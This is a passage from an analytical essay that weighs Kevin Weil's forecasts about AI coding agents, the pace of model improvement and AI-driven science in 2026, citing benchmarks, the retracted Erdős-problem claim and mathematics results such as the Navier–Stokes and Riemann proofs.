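This describes Cherny's team well. He used to spend about half his day typing code and the rest talking to users, planning and debugging. His team was hiring engineers as fast as it could, even though none of them needed to write code. At Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, some engineers "only look at the code when it's about to get deployed," Platformer reported.

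But someone has to check all that code and answer for it when it fails. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026 individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. Because its code needs this much checking, AI saves less time than its output suggests.

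Weil's forecast that people who aren't engineers would make software has held up better. Cherny's manager, who hadn't coded in 15 years, now writes code with AI, and so do the team's designer and product manager. Replit has replaced most of its analytics suppliers with tools its own employees built.

These examples come from companies that sell coding tools, so they probably show what is possible more than what is typical. Making software is also different from being responsible for it. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*, Willison advises programmers to "go wild" if bugs can hurt only them, but to take much more care once other people use the program.

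Weil thought AI would complement every job and not replace people entirely. Most of the technology executives Platformer interviewed in 2026 also expected demand for engineers to grow. The exception was Eugenia Kuyda, founder of the chatbot company Replika, who said in Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore* that junior staff had become too expensive compared with what an experienced engineer could do with AI. If many employers come to agree with her, Weil could be wrong about people trying to enter the profession, even if he is right about senior programmers.

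### Whether contests were a good guide to the job

A contest problem specifies exactly what the program must do, an automatic judge checks within moments whether it works, and nobody has to maintain the code afterward. In a programming job, finding out what the customer needs can be the hardest part, new code has to fit with code that other people wrote years ago, and a mistake may not show up for months.

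The model ratings from December 2025 support this objection. *DeepSeek-V3.2* includes results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from software projects:

| Model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1480 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2708 | 76.2% |
| GPT-5 | 2537 | 74.9% |

Codeforces ratings work like chess ratings, in which a 400-point lead means odds of about 10 to 1. Claude was rated more than 1,200 points below Gemini, so the odds against it in a contest would be roughly 1,000 to 1, yet it did slightly better at fixing real software.

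The best reply is that the same kind of training improved both contest results and ordinary programming. OpenAI's paper reports that o3, whose contest rating came from extra reinforcement learning, also scored 22.8 points higher than o1 on SWE-bench Verified. This fits Weil's argument on Overpowered that better reasoning would produce better code. Coding agents became good enough for much professional work within about eight months of the interview.

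Skill in programming contests was not enough for real software work, however. OpenAI's Codex team had to train its agent beyond competitive programming, according to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*. AI also didn't have to master contests first. According to Cherny, Claude Code was already writing all of its own code more than six months before AI beat the AtCoder finalists. Weil was right that AI would improve quickly at both kinds of programming, but o3's rank of 175th was poor evidence for when AI would take over writing code at work.

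## The forecasts of fast-improving models and of a breakthrough year for science

Weil's forecasts about agents and programming depended on his belief that AI models would keep improving very quickly. On Lenny's Podcast in April 2025, he said that the models then available were "the worst you'll ever use for the rest of your life" (Lenny's Newsletter, *OpenAI’s CPO on how AI changes must-have skills, moats, coding, startup playbooks*). He advised developers to build products that current models could barely support, because the next model would make them work.

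The remark is almost certain to come true, since it only requires that companies don't take their best models away, even if the next improvement is tiny. Weil took more of a risk with his claims about speed. He repeated his Las Vegas claim that OpenAI was releasing models faster, this time putting the gap between them at 3 to 4 months. *Kevin Weil on OpenAI and the Future of AI Products*, a summary of the same interview, also credits him with saying that models improve about tenfold a year. That number seems to come from the cost of using OpenAI's models, which had fallen a hundredfold in two years, and there is no comparable scale for how intelligent a model is.

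OpenAI more than kept up the pace. After GPT-5 in August 2025, it released at least GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.6, 6 and 6.2 by November 2026, or one model every two and a half months. But OpenAI decides what counts as a new model, and it can shorten the gaps by releasing smaller improvements. GPT-6 Astra came out about a week before OpenAI's big mathematics result of September 8, 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. That was about 13 months after GPT-5, the previous full generation.

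### From 5 percent to 60 percent

Weil also had a rule for how models improve at a single task. In the talk posted in June 2026, he said that they go from never managing a task to managing it 5 or 10 percent of the time. According to a16z speedrun, he said that six to twelve months later they manage it 60 or 80 percent of the time, and people wouldn't do the task without AI again. He had put this more loosely to founders in Berkeley in *How to Build Viral Products* (2025), saying that a model that works 10 to 30 percent of the time soon works 90 percent of the time.

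Reinforcement learning may explain such a jump. It rewards a model for right answers, so the model has little to learn from until it sometimes gets one. Users may also miss the stage when a model succeeds only occasionally, as Weil explained on OpenAI's podcast in *How AI is accelerating scientific discovery today and what's ahead* (2025). If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, someone who tries three times has only a 14 percent chance of seeing it succeed, and would need 14 tries for better than even odds. Most people give up long before that and decide the model can't do it, so its later success looks more sudden than it was.

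The table compares the rule with two benchmarks and with AI's success on unsolved mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many disciplines. Its early score comes from the paper in which Phan and colleagues introduced it, and the later score is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2. OSWorld is the test of desktop computer tasks on which OpenAI reported Operator's results.

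| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% with tools (November 2026) | 22 |
| OSWorld | 38.1% (January 2025) | 72.7% on a corrected version (February 2026) | 13 |
| Unsolved mathematics problems | 1–2% (estimate, January 2026) | 9% (a different set, October 2026) | 9 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the closest match to Weil's rule, because scores on it started at 8 percent. If scores rose steadily, the best model passed 60 percent after about 17 months, which is slower than he predicted but still very fast. Some of the gain may come from the tools. In October 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68 percent on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of the exam from the same makers.

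Models already scored well past 10 percent on OSWorld in January 2025, so it is a better test of the looser rule. The rule failed that test, since the best score 19 months later was only 86 percent.

By October 2026, AI had only just begun to solve unsolved mathematics problems. If Weil's rule holds for these problems, AI should become able to solve 60 to 80 percent of a similar set between April and October 2027.

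The larger problem is that Weil drew his rule from abilities that improved quickly. Few people discuss abilities that stayed at 5 percent, and benchmarks become famous partly because scores on them rise. A fair test would list every task on which models scored 5 to 10 percent on a given date and count how many reached 60 percent within a year. Without that count, a founder who builds a product around a barely working ability can't tell how likely that ability is to improve in time.

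### The Erdős post

In October 2025, soon after he started OpenAI for Science, Weil announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems." He added that it had made progress on 11 others and that all 21 had been open for decades. Erdős problems are questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, many of which remain unsolved.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks the problems, called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom's site listed a problem as open only to mean that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote "This is embarrassing." Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, joked that OpenAI had been "hoisted by their own GPTards," according to The Decoder. Weil deleted his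 post, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologized.

The mathematician Mark Sellke had posted that GPT-5 identified ten problems "listed as open," according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. That was accurate, but when Weil repeated the claim, he changed the phrase to "previously unsolved," which was false. He could have found this out by asking where any one of the ten solutions came from.

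GPT-5's work was still useful, as Bloom himself said. A keyword search fails when an earlier author used different terms or wrote in another language. On OpenAI's podcast, Weil described a researcher in optimization who was sure somebody had already had his idea but couldn't find any trace of it. GPT-5 found related work in a German PhD thesis from a different field, possibly economics. Similarly, when Alex Lupsasca, a physicist at OpenAI, pasted in an equation from his work on black holes, ChatGPT identified it and cited a paper for him to read.

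### What Weil forecast for 2026

Three months later, Weil made a prediction to MIT Technology Review that The Decoder used as a headline, *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*. He said that programmers who used AI heavily at the start of 2025 were early adopters, and that by the end of the year those who didn't were falling behind. He expected the same to be true of scientists by the end of 2026.

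Weil's forecast was mainly about how scientists would work. He said he didn't think models were ready to make great discoveries, though he was optimistic, and that science could speed up without an "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field." Earlier, in Berkeley, he had told the founders that they might look back in November 2026 and find that science had completely changed, but he also said "we're not proving the Riemann hypothesis yet."

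His evidence included scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry. GPT-4 scored 39 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 92 percent, compared with about 70 percent for human experts. The improvement is larger than it looks, because each question has four answer choices and guessing would score 25 percent.

But the questions in GPQA already have known answers. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 77 percent on competition-level problems but only 25 percent on open-ended research. The second score better indicates what a working scientist could expect from the model.

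Weil's other argument came from software. In Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), he said that programmers had sped up partly because models got better and partly because companies built AI into the tools they already used. The writing tool Prism was supposed to do the same for scientists, but OpenAI dropped Prism when it split up his group.

Weil's larger aim was to fit the next 25 years of science into five, so that the world would have the science of 2050 in 2030.

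### Mathematics in 2026

In January the mathematician Terence Tao reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved an Erdős problem more or less on its own. By early February, Bloom's site had marked 11 of the problems as solved with AI involvement since Christmas. Tao called these problems the "lowest hanging fruit" and estimated that AI could solve only 1 or 2 percent of open problems with minimal help. Many Erdős problems had stayed open for 50 years because hardly anyone had tried them.

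That explanation doesn't work for the unit distance problem, which OpenAI solved in May. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* dots on a sheet of paper can be exactly one inch apart. A row of dots gives *n* − 1 pairs and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, meaning that for any fixed δ above zero, the number of pairs would stay below *n*^(1+δ) once *n* is large enough.

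OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models disproved this by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for infinitely many values of *n*. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. The model replaced the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones with more symmetries. Most experts had tried to prove Erdős right, and few would have tried such a tedious approach without some sign that it would work. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto told Scientific American that AIs can play "in more treacherous waters than mathematicians without getting overwhelmed."

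Bloom, who had corrected Weil seven months earlier, helped explain the new proof. He asked whether it had taught mathematicians anything about the problem and answered "a moderated yes."

In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. It proved that, in the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, a fluid that starts out smooth can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 AI agents working for 88 hours.

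The agents relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumors about work by Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had solved related problems with help from several companies' models, and they announced their results 12 hours before OpenAI announced its own.

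On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI described 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6 percent of the problems it had tried. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days. For 42 percent of the results, it supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An earlier OpenAI announcement reported a success rate of 45 percent, so the rate may depend heavily on which problems a company chooses.

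The most famous result came from Anthropic. On November 20, almost exactly a year after Weil's remark in Berkeley, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, describes how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four separate computer checks on it and found no errors.

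*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that by early December, mathematicians and AI had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a full year was four. On this measure, mathematics progressed far more than five times as fast as before.

Besides solving problems, mathematicians build theories and find the right questions, and the mathematician Daniel Litt argues in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026) that models still struggle with both. The Navier–Stokes proof came a week later, but it doesn't answer his argument, because people had chosen that question long before. A related worry is that although mathematicians know the Riemann proof is correct, they will need a long time to understand why. It ran to more than 250,000 pages when written out in ordinary mathematics, according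 to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

This also delays any practical benefit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but had no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas.

### Laboratories and medicine

Evidence from the laboratory sciences is thinner. When Weil spoke to Accelerate Science Now in March 2026, the host's main example was OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which GPT-5 helped design more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins and cut the cost of making them by 40 percent. The saving is real, but making proteins more cheaply is a much smaller achievement than developing a new drug.

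AI also seems weaker at deciding what results mean. *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, by cpwalker, reports that one AI research system was right 85 percent of the time when it analyzed data but only 57.9 percent when it interpreted its findings. Those figures date from around the end of 2025, and newer models may do better.

Even with a perfect model, scientists would have to wait for experiments. If experiments take up half of a project's time and AI makes everything else ten times faster, the project still takes 55 percent as long as before, so it is less than twice as fast. For it to be five times faster, as Weil hoped, experiments could take up no more than a fifth of the original time, even if AI did the rest instantly.

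Weil's answer was to speed up the experiments too. He described robotic laboratories that run day and night, with a model learning from each result to choose the next experiment. Google DeepMind planned to open an automated laboratory in Britain in 2026 and expected its robots to make and test hundreds of materials a day.

This should work well for materials that a robot can make and test in an hour. It helps much less in medicine, where a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how many robots the company has. Novo Nordisk, a drug company, reportedly used Anthropic's Claude to cut the drafting of clinical study reports from more than 10 weeks to 10 minutes, but faster drafting doesn't shorten the trials themselves.

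### Whether 2026 matched 2025 in software

The best argument for Weil is that 2025 was also an uneven year for software. In the first half, AI slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's study, and coding agents became good enough to work unsupervised only in the last few months. Mathematics followed a similar course in 2026, from easy problems in January to the Riemann hypothesis in November. After OpenAI's October release, the mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that his discipline "will have to undergo a massive transformation," a claim at least as strong as most programmers would have made about their own field at the end of 2025.

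The best argument against Weil is that he said "science," and mathematics is the science most like programming. A computer can check a proof, as it can test code, without anyone ordering supplies or waiting for cells to grow, but most scientists don't work that way. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* identifies checking as the new bottleneck for research with AI agents, and in biology or medicine checking often means running another experiment.

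The largest results also came from different people than Weil had in mind. He told Accelerate Science Now that he wanted 100 scientists to win 100 Nobel Prizes using OpenAI's technology, and that the company's mission was not to win one itself. In 2026, most of the people who directed models at famous problems worked for the AI companies. The Association for Human Mathematics complained about the October release: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

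This may change soon, because the October results took an average of only about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing each. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which many university departments could afford.

For mathematics, Weil's comparison was if anything too cautious. Biology, chemistry and medicine in 2026 looked more like software at the *start* of 2025, when AI helped greatly with parts of the job but experts still had to do or check most of it. It is harder to say whether most scientists now lose out by not using AI, as he predicted, because a count of solved problems doesn't show how many researchers use it.
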